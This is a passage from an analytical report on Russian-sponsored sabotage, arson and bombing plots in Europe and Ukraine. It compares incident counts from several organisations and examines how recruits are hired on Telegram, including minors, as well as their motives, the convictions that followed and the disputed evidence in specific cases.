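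Mensah messaged Earl twenty minutes after the fire started and was soon asking for payment. According to BBC's *Dealer waged 'sustained terror campaign' for Russia in UK*, Earl's own pay fell short because he had gone ahead early without his handler's approval. The judge instead said that the people Earl worked for were dissatisfied with how clumsily the men had carried out the arson. Both may be true, since Privet Bot told Earl it had to approve the place and time of the next fire in advance. Earl told Reeves that the job had not met Wagner's standards and that there would be no money. If Earl did receive €5,000, he apparently kept it.

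The next targets were Hedonism, a wine shop, and Hide, a restaurant, both in Mayfair, central London. Their owner, Yevgeny Chichvarkin, is an exiled Russian businessman who criticises Vladimir Putin. Earl had someone film both places, and he and Reeves discussed kidnapping Chichvarkin and sending him to prison in Russia. Reeves asked Mensah whether he knew anyone who would cause an explosion in Mayfair for £20,000 to £30,000.

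Earl also agreed a price of £25,000 with Ashton Evans, a drug dealer in South Wales who had been his customer. Both said they wanted nobody hurt, though Earl knew there were homes above the shop. Evans later said he had only been stringing Earl along to get a refund for bad cocaine. The jury convicted Evans of failing to disclose information about terrorist acts.

By now Reeves knew that the work was for Wagner, but he did not withdraw, and he boasted about it to a friend. Mensah was not put off either, and in the judge's view was willing to take similar work once he knew the background. The judge accepted that Reeves may have been trying to trick Earl into paying what he thought he was owed, so the unpaid fee may have kept him talking. Police arrested Earl on 10 April 2024, before any attack in Mayfair. Counter Terrorism Policing's *Men who organised Russia-backed arson at London warehouse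 jailed* credits the speed of the investigation with preventing one.

The prosecution accepted that Reeves, Mensah, Rose and Asmena had not known the fire's purpose when they took part. Their lawyers argued that a terrorist motive they knew nothing about should not count against them. The judge disagreed, comparing them to a burglar paid to steal a locked case, who takes the risk that it holds medicine for a dying patient. Their ignorance reduced their sentences, but the terrorist connection still increased them. Everyone in the car was punished except the driver, who was acquitted. The sentences for Earl, Reeves and Evans also cover other crimes, including the Mayfair plot for Earl and drug dealing for Earl and Evans.

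### Belief or greed?

ICCT gives the group led by Earl as an example of believers, but the judge found that Earl's main motive was "simple and ugly greed" and that his approval of Russia's war "may have been role play". She also rejected his claim that Privet Bot had groomed him, since he was already running a profitable drug business.

The label cannot fit all five. Rose, Asmena and Mensah could not have burned the warehouse out of loyalty to a sponsor they did not know was involved, and Reeves wanted money for drugs. If the researchers gave all five the leader's motive, they overcounted believers by at least four in this case. The update does not explain how they coded motive or how many of the five they included.

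Earl himself is harder to classify. He sought out Wagner's channels and shared its propaganda, so a researcher relying on his messages could reasonably call him a believer. The judge discounted his ideology because it might have been an act, but she did not find that it was one. In an English court, a fact must be proved to the criminal standard before it can make a sentence heavier.

The wish to be important probably mattered as much to Earl as Russia or the fee. He told his handler that he could be "the best spy you have ever seen", and the judge thought he truly believed that he was involved in something significant. Police found a screenshot on his phone of a cryptocurrency holding worth £58,425, and images of cash in bundles of about £60,000, £40,000 and £75,000, so he did not need £9,000 badly enough to risk a life sentence for it. A dataset that sorts recruits by money and ideology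 would miss his wish to be important.

The researchers' broader claim, that payment motivated every recruit but one, has a similar problem. They include recruits who sympathised with the Kremlin, yet also describe the believers as acting from conviction. Almost everyone in these cases was offered money, but accepting it does not show that a person would have refused to act without it. It is safer to conclude that most recruits expected to be paid and few showed any sign of caring about Russia's cause.

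## What have Russia's recruits done in Europe, and how has the campaign changed?

The Leyton warehouse fire is one of 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026 that ICCT and GLOBSEC attribute to Russia. Other organisations' totals range from 59 to several hundred, mostly because they count different things and require different amounts of proof. Moscow rejects the accusation. Its foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, claimed in May 2026 that Western capitals had declared "a real hybrid war against Russia". "Hybrid" usually describes hostile acts that combine military and non-military means.

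### Why the totals differ

ICCT's researchers count attempted killings, assaults, abductions, arson, explosions, sabotage, vandalism and public disorder, according to Radio Svoboda's *С 2022 года Кремль провёл в Европе больше 150 гибридных атак*. They include a case only when they can confidently attribute it to the Kremlin.

The Associated Press instead counts an incident if a European government, prosecutor, intelligence service or other Western official has blamed Russia, a group linked to it, or its ally Belarus. Its first total, in early 2025, was 59 incidents, including hacking, propaganda and spying, according to The Independent's *This AP map shows sabotage across Europe*. The total had reached 145 in a later AP story carried by FOX 21, *Russia is trying to overwhelm Europe with its sabotage campaign*, and 191 by May 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russia is ramping up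 its attempts to kill opponents in Europe* (2026).

ACLED, a research organisation that tracks political violence, lists 190 events since 2022. The Associated Press has almost the same number, probably by coincidence. ACLED leaves out incidents that caused no physical damage or significant disruption, but includes those in which Russia is only suspected.

Germany's 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 are the largest figure for any one country, but also the least informative about Russia. The Moscow Times' *Russia Linked to 151 Hybrid Warfare Operations in Europe Since 2022* (2026) notes that they include repeated sightings of unidentified drones near airports and military sites. ICCT attributes only 15 incidents in Germany to Russia over four years. Some of the 320 must be unsolved Russian operations, and others will be hobby pilots, ordinary criminals or false alarms, but no one yet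 knows the proportions.

The German figures for 2026 have the same problem. Mediafax's *Incendii și atacuri tot mai dese asupra obiectivelor militare din Europa*, citing the BBC, reports that a federal police document listed more than 165 suspected sabotage cases by about early September, without naming culprits. Türkiye Gazetesi's *Türkiye hariç Avrupa'da sabotaj haritası! Rusya'nın gölgesi 17 ülkeye uzandı* reports that the federal police gave a broadcaster a figure in the "mid three digits" at the end of September, but this also covered possible surveillance.

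*Tracking the hybrid threats linked to Russia across Europe* (Flannery and Lopez Garrido, 2026) describes a broader database compiled by journalists from 17 public broadcasters. It includes airspace violations and the use of migrants to put pressure on borders, neither of which requires a recruit. One point on the map can represent a cluster of incidents. Moldova alone reported 84 drone incursions in 2026.

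| Who counted | Period | Total | What they counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICCT and GLOBSEC | February 2022 to February 2026 | 151 | Physical attacks and plots confidently attributed to Russia |
| Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times | February 2022 to May 2026 | 191 | Sabotage, arson and other disruption that Western officials link to Russia |
| ACLED | Since 2022 | 190 | Damage or serious disruption in which Russia is suspected |
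| German security agencies | 2025 | 320 | Suspected sabotage in Germany, whoever was responsible |
| Public broadcasters, in Flannery and Lopez Garrido | April to mid-October 2026 | Hundreds | Physical incidents, including drones and border pressure |

### Is the campaign growing?

Every count shows a steep rise in 2024. CSIS's *Russia's Shadow War Against the West* found that attacks nearly tripled from 2023. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, found that they almost quadrupled, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russian sabotage operations in Europe almost quadrupled in 2024* (2026). ICCT dates 64 of its 151 incidents to 2024.

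The number of incidents probably did not collapse in the second half of 2025, although ICCT found only 12 for that period and the first weeks of 2026. Of the 41 cases it added in its February 2026 update, 20 dated from 2024 and came to light only later. The count of 12 will therefore rise as investigations end. IISS, which counts Russian hybrid activity more broadly, recorded 61 incidents between September and December 2025.

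The best evidence on the latest period comes from the newest IISS paper, published in November 2026 and summarised in The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year*. Sabotage linked to Russian intelligence rose 16 percent in the 12 months to September 2026. Arson attacks rose from 7 to 14, and incidents with explosive devices from 4 to 11.

IISS also gives these figures as shares of all recorded incidents, which imply that the total fell from about 100 to about 90. So Russia seems to have done somewhat less overall, and more of it was violent. The numbers are small, though, and one active group could account for several of the extra fires.

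### Where the attacks happen

Poland has the most incidents in ICCT's dataset, with 31. France has 20, Lithuania and Germany 15 each, Britain 12 and Estonia 11. ICCT concludes that support for Ukraine is the most important factor in Russia's choice of targets, but the Scandinavian countries have seen few incidents despite giving Ukraine a great deal of support. ICCT hypothesizes that Russia may have subcontracted some Scandinavian work to Iran.

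Geography may explain more. Weapons and supplies for Ukraine pass through Poland and Germany, which account for more than half of the incidents that IISS recorded between October 2025 and September 2026. Of all incidents in that year, 28 percent were attacks on the arms industry, 22 percent on transport and 7 percent on energy. This explanation fits France less well, since several incidents there were attempts to set ethnic and religious groups against each other.

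### Fires

TVP World's *Over 50 European hybrid attacks attributed to Russia, journalists find* lists major fires in Vilnius and Warsaw among the attacks publicly linked to Russia. The Vilnius fire was the 2024 arson at an IKEA store.

In September 2024, according to ICCT, a network under the GRU used at least six people in two attempts to burn equipment at a company in Lithuania that makes military goods for Ukraine. A Spanish citizen and a man with Spanish and Colombian citizenship made the first attempt. A Russian and a Belarusian then travelled from Spain for the second, but failed to set the equipment alight. A Cuban was also sent to assess the damage, and a Colombian in Spain acted as intermediary.

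The two attempts on one company involved at least six people. The group also used an inspector, whereas arsonists usually film their own work. ICCT connects the group to other Colombians, including one involved in arson in Poland and the Czech Republic and another who plotted attacks in Romania.

### Parcels

In 2024, parcels sent by courier exploded at shipping facilities in Germany and Britain. Western officials suspected that Russian intelligence was preparing to put bombs on cargo planes to the United States and Canada. Mediafax reports that one parcel caught fire before workers could load it onto a DHL cargo plane. The parcels were potentially far more dangerous than the early recruits' attacks with petrol, because a fire in the air could have killed the crew.

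Sending a parcel requires little of a recruit, who may not know what is inside. IISS says the same of some of the people it classes as unskilled. But building the device takes skills that a stranger from a jobs chat does not have. The parcel plot therefore combined professionals with disposable couriers two years before the attack in Leipzig.

One courier in the plot also carried explosives in tins disguised as canned corn between Lithuania, Germany and Poland. Polish authorities say the GRU planned to attach them to drones for attacks in the three countries, including during matches of the 2024 European football championship. In August 2024, after a tip from Poland, Lithuanian police found two such tins in a cemetery in Kaunas. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, citing Politico, reports that investigators believe a Ukrainian left them there on instructions from Russian intelligence.

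In October 2025, Romanian and Polish authorities said they had foiled a similar plot, this one to mail two incendiary parcels through Nova Poshta, a Ukrainian courier company, and burn down its building in central Bucharest. Poland arrested one Ukrainian and Romania arrested two more.

### Staged provocations

Some recruits did little physical damage because their task was to stir up anger between parts of the public. In September 2025 Serbia arrested 11 of its citizens who had travelled around Europe in changing groups. According to ICCT, investigators linked them to green paint on Jewish sites in and around Paris, stickers with genocidal messages, skeletons at Berlin's Brandenburg Gate and severed pigs' heads outside mosques. French authorities blamed interference by the Russian state.

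A man who is still at large reportedly trained the group in Serbia for these missions. Training is surprising for work that needs only a brush and a car, and it suggests that the sponsor cared how the scenes would look. The 11 also went out repeatedly, so they were closer to a retained network than to single-use agents.

Such acts are cheap and hard to count. For example, German authorities suspect Russia of having scores of car exhausts blocked with foam before an election, which could be counted as one incident or dozens.

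### The Polish railway

In November 2025 a train carrying almost 500 people stopped suddenly in eastern Poland. A fallen power cable had shattered some of its windows, and the rails ahead of it were damaged. Elsewhere on the same route, which carries deliveries to Ukraine, explosives went off beneath a moving freight train. FOX 21 reported that nobody was hurt and the damage was limited.

Polish Prime Minister Donald Tusk called the explosion an "unprecedented act of sabotage" and later said it was probably meant to destroy a train, according to UA.News' *Europe is under threat from Russian sabotage operations*. Poland blamed Russian intelligence and sent 10,000 troops to guard infrastructure.

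ICCT describes the perpetrators as three Ukrainians who entered Poland for the attack and went straight back to Belarus. One of them had reportedly worked with Russian services before. Unlike the men at Leyton, they also had an escape route to a state allied with Russia.

### Plots to kill

Three Western intelligence officials told the Associated Press (AP) that Russia has stepped up attempts to kill its opponents in Europe since 2022, and one of them said, "There is political authorization." The AP reports that Moscow now uses recruited proxies for these attempts as well.

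Its main example is Vladimir Osechkin, a Russian human-rights activist living in the French resort of Biarritz. According to French court documents, a group of Russian men filmed his house for several hours in April 2025, and investigators suspect they were preparing for a killing. France detained four men in October. Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, saw no "need" to comment.

### From single recruits to trained networks?

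Russia may have professionalised its recruiters before the people they recruit. European officials told the Financial Times that the former Wagner men now hiring saboteurs, and veterans of Prigozhin's online propaganda operation, the "Troll Factory", do well because they "speak the same language" as the people they approach. One official called them "effective — if crude". Better recruiters can find more people, but they may be just as inexperienced as earlier recruits.

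Poland's Internal Security Agency (ABW) reported a larger change in May 2026. It said that in 2023 Russian services still mainly used one-time agents hired online. In 2024 and 2025 they put more effort into "complex sabotage cells" based on organised crime, preferred former soldiers, police officers and Wagner fighters, and trained more agents in Russia. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Poland warns Russia is moving from low-cost recruits to professional sabotage cells* reports that the ABW opened 69 espionage investigations in 2024 and 2025, as many as between 1991 and 2023, and that 62 people had been arrested.

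Poland is the campaign's main target, so the ABW sees more of it than almost any other service. But the number of investigations depends on the agency's effort as well as Russia's, and it doesn't show how skilled the suspects were.

Other evidence suggests that Russia has added professionals without giving up amateurs. IISS divides the people involved into unskilled proxies, semi-skilled proxies and Russian intelligence officers. The unskilled are still by far the largest group, though more of the semi-skilled now use complex methods such as homemade bombs. Some of these bombs have timed or remote detonators, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian sabotage attacks across Europe fall short of strategic goals*. In *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* (Sahuquillo, 2026), Jan Paďourek, a former deputy head of Czech foreign intelligence, says that Moscow now relies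 more heavily on collaborators it recruits blindly on social media.

The word "shift" therefore overstates the case. The ABW says Russia was moving towards cells in 2024, but ICCT recorded more attacks that year than in any other, and the perpetrators in its data are overwhelmingly ordinary citizens.

There is clearer evidence that Russia keeps using some networks. IISS analysts see signs that one network coordinates attacks in several countries, alongside separate groups that may compete with one another. Arresting the members of one group would not stop the others. The analysts also found that incidents come in waves, which may indicate central planning.

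### The attack at Leipzig/Halle airport

On 4 August 2026 a drone carrying explosives struck a Ukrainian An-124, a large cargo plane, at Leipzig/Halle airport in eastern Germany, but the explosives did not go off. An-124s have carried military supplies for Ukraine from the airport.

The German government formally blamed Russia on 1 September. Interior Minister Alexander Dobrindt called the incident an attempted terrorist attack that required "a high level of technical expertise and considerable organizational effort". He said the available information pointed to "low-level agents" acting for Russian state authorities, and that the incident fitted a familiar pattern of Russian operations. He did not name suspects or explain how investigators had connected them to Russian intelligence, because the investigation was ongoing.

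Nearly everything else comes from newspapers and broadcasters citing investigators, unnamed officials or confidential files. The Insider's *German investigators identify Russian and Belarusian suspects in Leipzig airport drone attack* (2026) relays reports by Süddeutsche Zeitung, NDR and WDR about two suspects. The outlets said one man organised the logistics and flew out of Berlin two days before the attack. Investigators reportedly identified the other by matching DNA on equipment to police records in Lithuania and Finland.

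Welt am Sonntag named them as Oleg L. and Andrei K. According to The Insider, the newspaper reported that German agencies believe Oleg L. is a GRU officer, and that they knew of his possible GRU ties when he entered the country but did not put him under surveillance. Andrei K. is also suspected of burning a hardware store in the Polish city of Łódź in 2024.

The press accounts disagree on several points:

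- The first reports gave Oleg L. a Latvian passport and Andrei K. a Russian one. Welt am Sonntag called them Russian and Belarusian.
- Welt am Sonntag reported that two of three drones were destroyed on take-off. The Wall Street Journal, as relayed in Censor.NET's *Putin has ordered new wave of sabotage attacks in Europe*, reported that one hit a second aircraft and another exploded near the perimeter.
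- Oleg L. is a GRU officer in one account and a former Russian soldier whom the GRU recruited in another.
- Politico's sources put Unit 29155, a GRU unit that Western governments link to destabilising operations, at the centre of the wider campaign. The Wall Street Journal's sources named the Special Tasks Service, which the GRU formed in 2023 by merging several units. If 29155 was one of those units, both could be right.

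Investigators also noticed that the Leipzig explosives resembled those hidden in Lithuania in 2024 and 2025. Bild reported a DNA match with the 2024 fire at DHL's Leipzig logistics centre, but did not say whose DNA it was. The similar devices and the reported DNA match make a connection to the parcel plot plausible, although similar devices alone do not prove a single operation.

European officials told The Wall Street Journal that, according to US intelligence, Putin personally ordered the campaign to intensify, with Leipzig among the first attacks. The newspaper also reported that the network used Serbia as a hub and that Serbia had arrested seven suspects. No court has convicted any of them.

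Russia denies involvement. Its embassy in Berlin called the incident a "hastily concocted provocation", and Putin asked, "Where is the evidence?" Germany has published little evidence. It nevertheless closed Russia's consulate general in Bonn and the Russian House, a cultural centre in Berlin. Moscow withdrew its consent for the German consulate general in St Petersburg and closed the Goethe-Institut, Germany's cultural institute, throughout Russia.

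If the reports about the suspects are correct, the Leipzig attack involved both a professional spy and a recruit. A suspected officer prepared the attack in person, which the remote model was supposed to make unnecessary, and left before it happened. Another suspect, who may have started with a shop fire in Poland, stayed to help carry it out. His path looks like the escalation Riehle describes, with the GRU keeping a recruit for two years and giving him a much harder job. However, he is only one man, and neither accusation against him has been proved.

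### After Leipzig

Fires and plots at defence companies followed in August. Slovak police said they had stopped an arson attack on a Ukrainian-owned drone maker and arrested three people who "were following orders". In Poland a masked man threw incendiary devices at the drone maker WB Group, and Tusk blamed Russia. Estonia arrested two suspects after a fire at Milrem Robotics in Tallinn, and its prime minister took the possibility of Russian sabotage seriously. Arms companies in Bulgaria and Italy also had fires, but investigators had not established who, if anyone, had started them.

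Richterova told the BBC that such intense attacks on military targets were unusual. The overall pace of incidents was not unusual, though. IISS counted 25 in August and September 2026, or about 12 a month, compared with about 15 a month in the last four months of 2025.

The campaign continued to use cheap recruits. In September, after a call from a witness, Munich police arrested two Bulgarians suspected of throwing incendiary devices from a moving car near several defence companies. Arsonists then attacked ground stations of the satellite internet service Starlink in Poland, Bulgaria and Lithuania between 23 September and 18 October. Germany arrested two Turkish citizens at Poland's request, and the four countries planned a joint investigation.

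Governments have also started to accuse Russia of larger plans. *Russia Launching Near-Daily Attacks Across Europe* (Ljunggren, 2026) describes two cases from November. Estonia blamed Russia for attempted sabotage at a drone factory and said it would close the border for six months from 1 December. The Kremlin replied that Estonia was "on the verge of triggering open war". In Poland, the newspaper Rzeczpospolita reported that Russia had planned a mass-casualty attack near the border with Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic, and intended to blame Ukraine.

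## How have Russia and Ukraine used online recruits against each other?

If Ukraine's figures are roughly right, Russian services have recruited far more people inside Ukraine than in the rest of Europe. The SBU, Ukraine's security service, says that 365 minors made up 26.4 percent of the people Russia recruited for sabotage and terrorist attacks between 2024 and November 2026, according to Fakty ICTV's *Підпали, вибухівка і диверсії* (2026). That implies about 1,380 recruits, compared with the 172 ICCT has identified elsewhere in Europe since 2022. The true gap is probably smaller, because ICCT counts more strictly than the SBU, which serves one side in the war and sets its own criteria for who counts as a recruit. Russia's FSB likewise accuses Ukraine of hiring Russians on Telegram to burn aviation and railway equipment.

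### Wartime targets

Recruits inside Ukraine can hurt the army directly, whereas most recruits in the rest of Europe attack targets that support Ukraine from abroad, such as a warehouse of satellite equipment. Ukrainian prosecutors list vehicles, railway signalling equipment, electricity substations, government buildings, post offices and mobile phone equipment among the targets in Ukraine. Many of the vehicles belong to soldiers. Handlers have also sent people to attack military conscription offices.

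Other recruits find targets for Russian strikes. Near Kharkiv, the SBU detained two groups of 15- and 16-year-olds who had been photographing Ukrainian air defences. According to the SBU, handlers sent the teenagers coordinates as part of an online "quest", and Russia later used the results to strike the city (LB.ua's *FT*, 2026, relaying the Financial Times). A recruit who photographs a railway line in Poland cannot do that kind of harm, because Russia is not firing missiles at Poland.

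The tasks Russia gives recruits in Ukraine have become more violent. Vasyl Bohdan, who heads youth crime prevention for the national police, says in Ukrainska Pravda's *СБУ* (2025) that child recruitment began in April 2024 and peaked late that summer. The usual task then was to burn a car or a relay cabinet, a trackside box of signalling equipment. Cases later fell, but the tasks became worse. SBU spokesman Artem Dekhtyarenko says Russia began recruiting people, including children, for bombings at the start of 2025. The *Report on the Human Rights Situation in Ukraine* (2025) by OHCHR, the UN's human rights office, dates the change to the end of 2024. Prosecutors told the office that 19 boys and four girls had made or planted homemade bombs on recruiters' instructions in the six months to May 2025.

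Police also suspect a 17-year-old girl in the Zhytomyr region of killing a 27-year-old soldier on Russian orders. The foreign connection is less clear in a case near Uzhhorod, in western Ukraine, where a ninth-grade pupil shot a classmate with a pistol. Police classified the shooting as a terrorist act. According to Ukrinform's *Russian special services draw 260 Ukrainian children into criminal activities*, the boy said he had received threats against his relatives, reportedly from unidentified people he had met through an online game.

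### How many recruits are children?

Eleven of the 172 recruits in ICCT's data, about 6 percent, were under 18. The share in Ukraine is several times higher. The SBU put it at 22 percent in April 2025, and Ukrainian services told the Financial Times that minors were about 21 percent of the people they detained in 2025. The two Ukrainian shares and the latest figure of 26.4 percent differ too little to show a trend.

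The totals vary widely, although all come from Ukrainian authorities. They include the figure in the Council of Europe's *Information Note on the involvement and recruitment of minors in committing crimes* (2025), a legal opinion by consultants who worked from a briefing by Ukrainian prosecutors.

| Source of the figure | Period | Minors | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutors, in the Council of Europe's note | To 13 March 2025 | At least 150 | Arson and bombings organised by online recruiters |
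| Prosecutors, in OHCHR's report | December 2024 to May 2025 | 95 | New national security cases |
| Deputy prosecutor general, in Ukrinform | To about May 2026 | 260 | Children drawn into crime by Russian services |
| SBU, in Fakty ICTV | 2024 to November 2026 | 365 | Recruits for sabotage and terrorism |
| Prosecutors, in Fakty ICTV | February 2022 to November 2026 | 45 | Suspects whom prosecutors formally accuse of working for Russian recruiters |

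The SBU's latest figure is eight times the prosecutors'. Age explains only a small part of the difference. Criminal liability in Ukraine starts at 14 at the earliest, and the deputy prosecutor general, Viktor Lohachov, said that 50 of the 260 children in his count were under 15 and the youngest was 11.

The conviction figures also seem inconsistent. Prosecutors told OHCHR that courts had convicted 42 children by the end of May 2025, but told Radio Svoboda that the total was 23 by November 2026. A running total cannot fall, so the two numbers must cover different things. The higher one probably includes every child convicted of certain offences against national security, and the lower one only those for whom prosecutors could link the recruiter to Russia. If so, the SBU attributes far more cases of teenage recruitment to Russia than prosecutors have been willing to in court.

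SBU counts suggest that it has detained minors at a fairly steady pace. By mid-2025 it had detained more than 700 people since spring 2024, about 175 of them minors, according to Perepechko's *Since spring 2024, over 700 people recruited by the Russian Federation*. That is about a dozen minors a month, and another 190 were added over the next year and a half, or about eleven a month. In Kharkiv, though, child recruitment cases have fallen. Prosecutors there recorded 19 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and six in roughly the first half of 2026, according to ZMINA's *Forty-four cases of child recruitment by Russian special services uncovered in Kharkiv* (2026).

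### What the teenagers describe

Journalists and UN monitors have interviewed some of the recruits, so this part of the evidence does not come only from the SBU. For *Russia Recruits Ukrainian Children for Sabotage*, the Institute for War and Peace Reporting (IWPR), a non-profit news organisation, spoke to three 15-year-olds in Kharkiv, whom it identified by initials.

D said he first got about $10 for posting a job advert on Telegram, and then twice as much for painting an insult to President Volodymyr Zelensky on a wall. His handler then offered about $240 for burning power equipment at a railway station and threatened to harm his father if he refused. D said he was scared for his father and also wanted to buy food and clothes.

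M said a friend had shown her a Telegram group offering $1,000 to $3,000. She refused when she learned the job was arson, so the recruiter asked her to help catch a corrupt police officer instead. In December 2024 she left a package in a bin outside a police station, thinking it held a listening device. The package was a bomb, and it narrowly missed two officers and two other people.

M had an obvious reason to claim that she did not know. But Dekhtyarenko, an SBU spokesman with little reason to make excuses for recruits, also says that handlers deceived some of them, although he thinks most acted knowingly.

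Handlers may not need to search much for recruits. OHCHR describes a 16-year-old girl who posted a message looking for work and gave her age. A Russian-speaking man offered her money to burn vehicles or deliver explosives to a conscription office in the Odesa region. She agreed, then changed her mind, and he threatened her younger siblings.

Few of these teenagers seem to have cared about Russia's cause. A Kharkiv prosecutor told IWPR that only one of the minors under investigation there had expressed pro-Russian views. The SBU says 55 percent of recruits of all ages were unemployed and only 7 percent had a criminal record, compared with about a quarter in ICCT's dataset. Recruiters often tell teenagers they are too young to be punished, but they can be punished for serious crimes from the age of 14.

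### Three convictions

Ukrainian courts give adults long sentences. On 3 December 2026 the SBU announced that an unemployed man from Cherkasy, in central Ukraine, had received 15 years. UA.News' *Russian agent sentenced to 15 years for setting fire to Ukrzaliznytsia equipment* (2026) reports that Russian services recruited him through Telegram channels. In February he burned the relay and battery cabinets for a set of railway signals and filmed the fire for his handler. A Kyiv court gave three other men 15 years each for burning railway equipment and a soldier's vehicle. In Britain, which is not at war, Jakeem Rose got eight years for lighting the much more destructive warehouse fire in Leyton.

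A court in the Odesa region sentenced an unemployed man to ten years in prison. According to Interfax-Ukraine, he was looking for easy money on Telegram when a Russian representative contacted him. He burned a Mitsubishi used by soldiers, then set fire to a village community club, which had no military value. Prosecutors say the handler wanted footage of the arson. A few weeks later, it appeared on a pro-Russian Telegram channel, supposedly as proof that the region had a pro-Russian "underground". The man did not plead guilty.

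The third case involved two 27-year-old foreigners who resemble ICCT's "travellers". The SBU describes them only as citizens of a neighbouring European country. Censor.NET's *Arson attacks ordered by Russia* reports that one of them attracted Russian attention with pro-war comments on Telegram, then recruited the other. Their handlers sent them to Ukraine, where they burned an administrative building the day after checking into a hotel near Chernivtsi. The SBU arrested them in November 2025 in the neighbouring Ivano-Frankivsk region, where they planned to burn a village council. Each received a 12-year sentence.

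All these accounts come from the SBU or prosecutors, and they leave out the defence's side except for the Odesa man's plea. The film of the club fire is the easiest part for outsiders to check because it was published.

### Did handlers kill their own recruits?

On 11 March 2025 a bomb exploded in Ivano-Frankivsk while two boys were carrying it, killing the 17-year-old and injuring two passers-by. His 15-year-old friend lost both legs. The SBU and police say that Russian services detonated the bomb remotely. According to the SBU, as reported in Puls24's *Русите регрутираат деца, најмалото има 13 години*, the handlers had been tracking the boys by GPS.

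Other accounts are more cautious. According to Dziennik.pl's *Gra o śmierć. Zdradzają Ukrainę nawet za nowy telefon*, the Financial Times reported that the bomb went off early, most probably by remote control. IWPR writes only that it detonated "prematurely". OHCHR, citing the Ukrainian authorities, counts the boys among children killed or hurt while handling explosives, along with a 15-year-old who died in Kharkiv a month earlier.

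The account of V, the third teenager IWPR interviewed, gives some support to the accusation. His handler offered him $1,000 to build a remotely controlled bomb, and another $7,000 if he also installed a camera near the police station where he was to leave the bomb. V said he was afraid they would set it off in his hands. It exploded almost as soon as he put it down, and he barely escaped. M also set up a camera before leaving her package. A handler who can watch the entrance and trigger the bomb may not care whether the person who delivered it has got away.

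In Ivano-Frankivsk, however, the bomb exploded before the boys reached the place where they were to leave it. Detonating it deliberately at that point would have wasted the attack, unless the handler mainly wanted to silence them or thought police were about to catch them. Homemade bombs can also go off by accident. The SBU has a reason to favor the explanation of deliberate detonation, because it supports the agency's warning to teenagers that anyone who asks them to "just deliver a package" wants them dead. Deliberate detonation is plausible, but outsiders cannot confirm it without forensic evidence or the handler's messages.

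The SBU and local officials describe other cases in the same way. On 14 February 2025 a bomb outside a café in Mykolaiv, in southern Ukraine, killed a woman and three soldiers and wounded seven people. According to NikVesti's *Кожен п'ятий завербований спецслужбами РФ в Україні — неповнолітній* (2025), police say the woman had brought the bomb, and they detained four teenagers aged 14 to 17 on suspicion of preparing the attack. In March they detained a 19-year-old student suspected of planning to bomb a police building in the same city. The regional governor, Vitaliy Kim, said the Russians had meant to blow her up too. Obozrevatel's *"Остаются в опасности"* reports a similar claim about recruits in Zaporizhzhia and says that Russians call such people *odnorazki*, or "disposables".

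If the SBU is right about even one of these cases, at least some handlers in Ukraine meant their recruits to die, and Riehle's objection to the word "disposable" does not hold for them.

### Who is giving the orders?

Ukrainian investigators often don't know who sent the instructions. In mid-2025 the Council of Europe's consultants wrote that prosecutors had not charged the recruiters because nobody had identified them. The prosecutors' working hypothesis was that the recruiters formed one centralised group.

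OHCHR nevertheless found the allegations against Russia credible. Some recruiters used Russian phone numbers, and some asked about troop movements or radio traffic. The strongest evidence is that Russian forces attacked locations that recruiters had shared earlier, which suggests that the recruiters were connected to the Russian military. This evidence comes from Ukrainian law enforcement, though, and doesn't show who ordered a particular car fire.

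Digi24's *Adolescenți ucraineni recrutați de spionii ruși prin Telegram și jocuri online* notes that Schemes, an investigative project of Radio Liberty, reported in October 2024 that Russian services were recruiting teenagers to burn military vehicles and recruitment offices. It is hard to think of another sponsor with a reason to pay for so many such attacks, so the general accusation is well founded, but each case still needs its own proof. Ukrainian prosecutors have since charged six Russian servicemen with recruiting minors to fight for Russia rather than to commit sabotage.

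### Are the children suspects or victims?

Ukraine had convicted 42 recruited children by May 2025. Seven boys went to prison for between three and a half and ten years, and the other 35 children received non-custodial sentences. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) visited detention centres nine times, interviewed 18 detained children and found their conditions adequate. A UN official told Euronews that the children suffer "double victimisation", first from the recruiters and then from prosecution.

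Using a child under 15 to take an active part in hostilities is a war crime, and international courts have counted spying as taking an active part. The Council of Europe's consultants think the charge could fit some recruiters. But four-fifths of the children Lohachov counted were 15 or older, so the charge would not apply to most recruiters. Prosecutors would also have to connect the child's task to the fighting, which would be hard in a case such as a fire at a village club. The consultants recommend starting with cases in which the recruiter belongs to Russia's armed forces and the target is military.

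Ukrainian lawyers disagree about whether recruiting children for sabotage is a war crime. Andriy Andrushko, of Uzhhorod National University, told IWPR that sabotage and terrorist attacks could count as participation in hostilities, which would make recruited children victims of a war crime. Oksana Bronevitska, of the Lviv State University of Internal Affairs, would limit the war crime charge to recruiting minors for combat and call the rest terrorism or sabotage, though both think the children should be punished.

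### Ukraine's alleged recruits in Russia

Russia says Ukraine recruits in almost the same way. On 9 October 2026 the FSB announced that courts had sentenced 39 people from 17 Russian regions to between 10 and 26 years in prison. It said they had burned aviation equipment and transport and communications facilities, or prepared sabotage on the railways, for Ukrainian intelligence. According to *Завербованных через Telegram 39 россиян осудили за поджоги и диверсии* (2026), from the Russian state television channel Zvezda, recruiters found them in Telegram groups for people who wanted to earn money quickly. *俄安全局：39名纵火和策划破坏铁路的犯罪分子获刑最高26年* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, adds that they were born between 1995 and 2010, so at least one was no older than 16.

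The accusation is plausible because Ukraine has a military interest in damaging aircraft and railways far behind the front. But in its announcement, as both outlets reported it, the FSB named no defendant, court or Ukrainian officer, so outsiders cannot check the cases.

The FSB says that handlers blocked the recruits after the job or paid them much less than promised. It would probably say this even if it were false, because it wants to deter recruits. But this detail deserves more trust than the rest because participants in RUSI's workshop heard the same about Russia's handlers in Europe.

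Confessions in Russian custody are weak evidence. OHCHR interviewed 21 civilians whom Russia had detained in occupied Ukraine, and 19 described torture or other ill-treatment, including mock executions and waterboarding. These accounts don't concern the 39 people in the FSB's announcement, but they are a good reason to want evidence beyond confessions. Confessions in Ukrainian custody may also be unreliable. Of 95 prisoners of war held by Ukraine whom OHCHR interviewed, 59 described torture or ill-treatment, mostly before they reached official camps.

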